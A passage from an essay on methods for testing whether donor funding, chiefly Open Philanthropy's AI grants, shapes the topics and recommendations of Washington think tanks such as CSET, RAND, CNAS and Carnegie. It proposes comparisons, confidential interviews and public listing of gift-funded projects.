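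Recommendations need a separate comparison. If grantees wrote more about accidents but kept their earlier views on licensing or export controls, the money probably affected their questions more than their conclusions. If their recommendations also moved closer to the funder's position, and did so more than the unfunded group's, that would be evidence of influence. If neither their topics nor their recommendations changed, but they had agreed with the funder from the start, selection would be the better explanation. The funder's position would have to be determined from statements it made before each grant, so that nobody could choose a convenient one afterward.

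Bertrand and colleagues ran a similar test on corporate grants. The comments they studied end in 2016 and the donors are corporate foundations, so their results don't cover Open Philanthropy's AI grants in Washington. Researchers could apply the same method to think tanks funded by Google, Microsoft or Amazon by comparing the think tanks' comments on federal AI rules with the companies' own.

The test would work better for RAND, CNAS and the Carnegie Endowment than for CSET, which published nothing before its first grant. For CSET, researchers could look at what changed after Open Philanthropy stopped appearing among its annual donors in 2025. But a new director who had once worked for Open Philanthropy took over the same year, so it would be hard to separate her effect from that of the money. The small number of grants is a problem for all four think tanks, and a donor may pick people who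 were about to change their minds anyway.

Publications also can't show what researchers decided not to write. Interviewers could ask grantees in confidence which projects they had dropped and why, and ask the same questions of researchers with other sources of money. Think tanks could help by listing each gift-funded project when it begins, with its research question and the expected date of the report. Some projects fail for ordinary reasons, but outsiders could at least see whether the missing reports were mostly ones likely to disappoint a donor.
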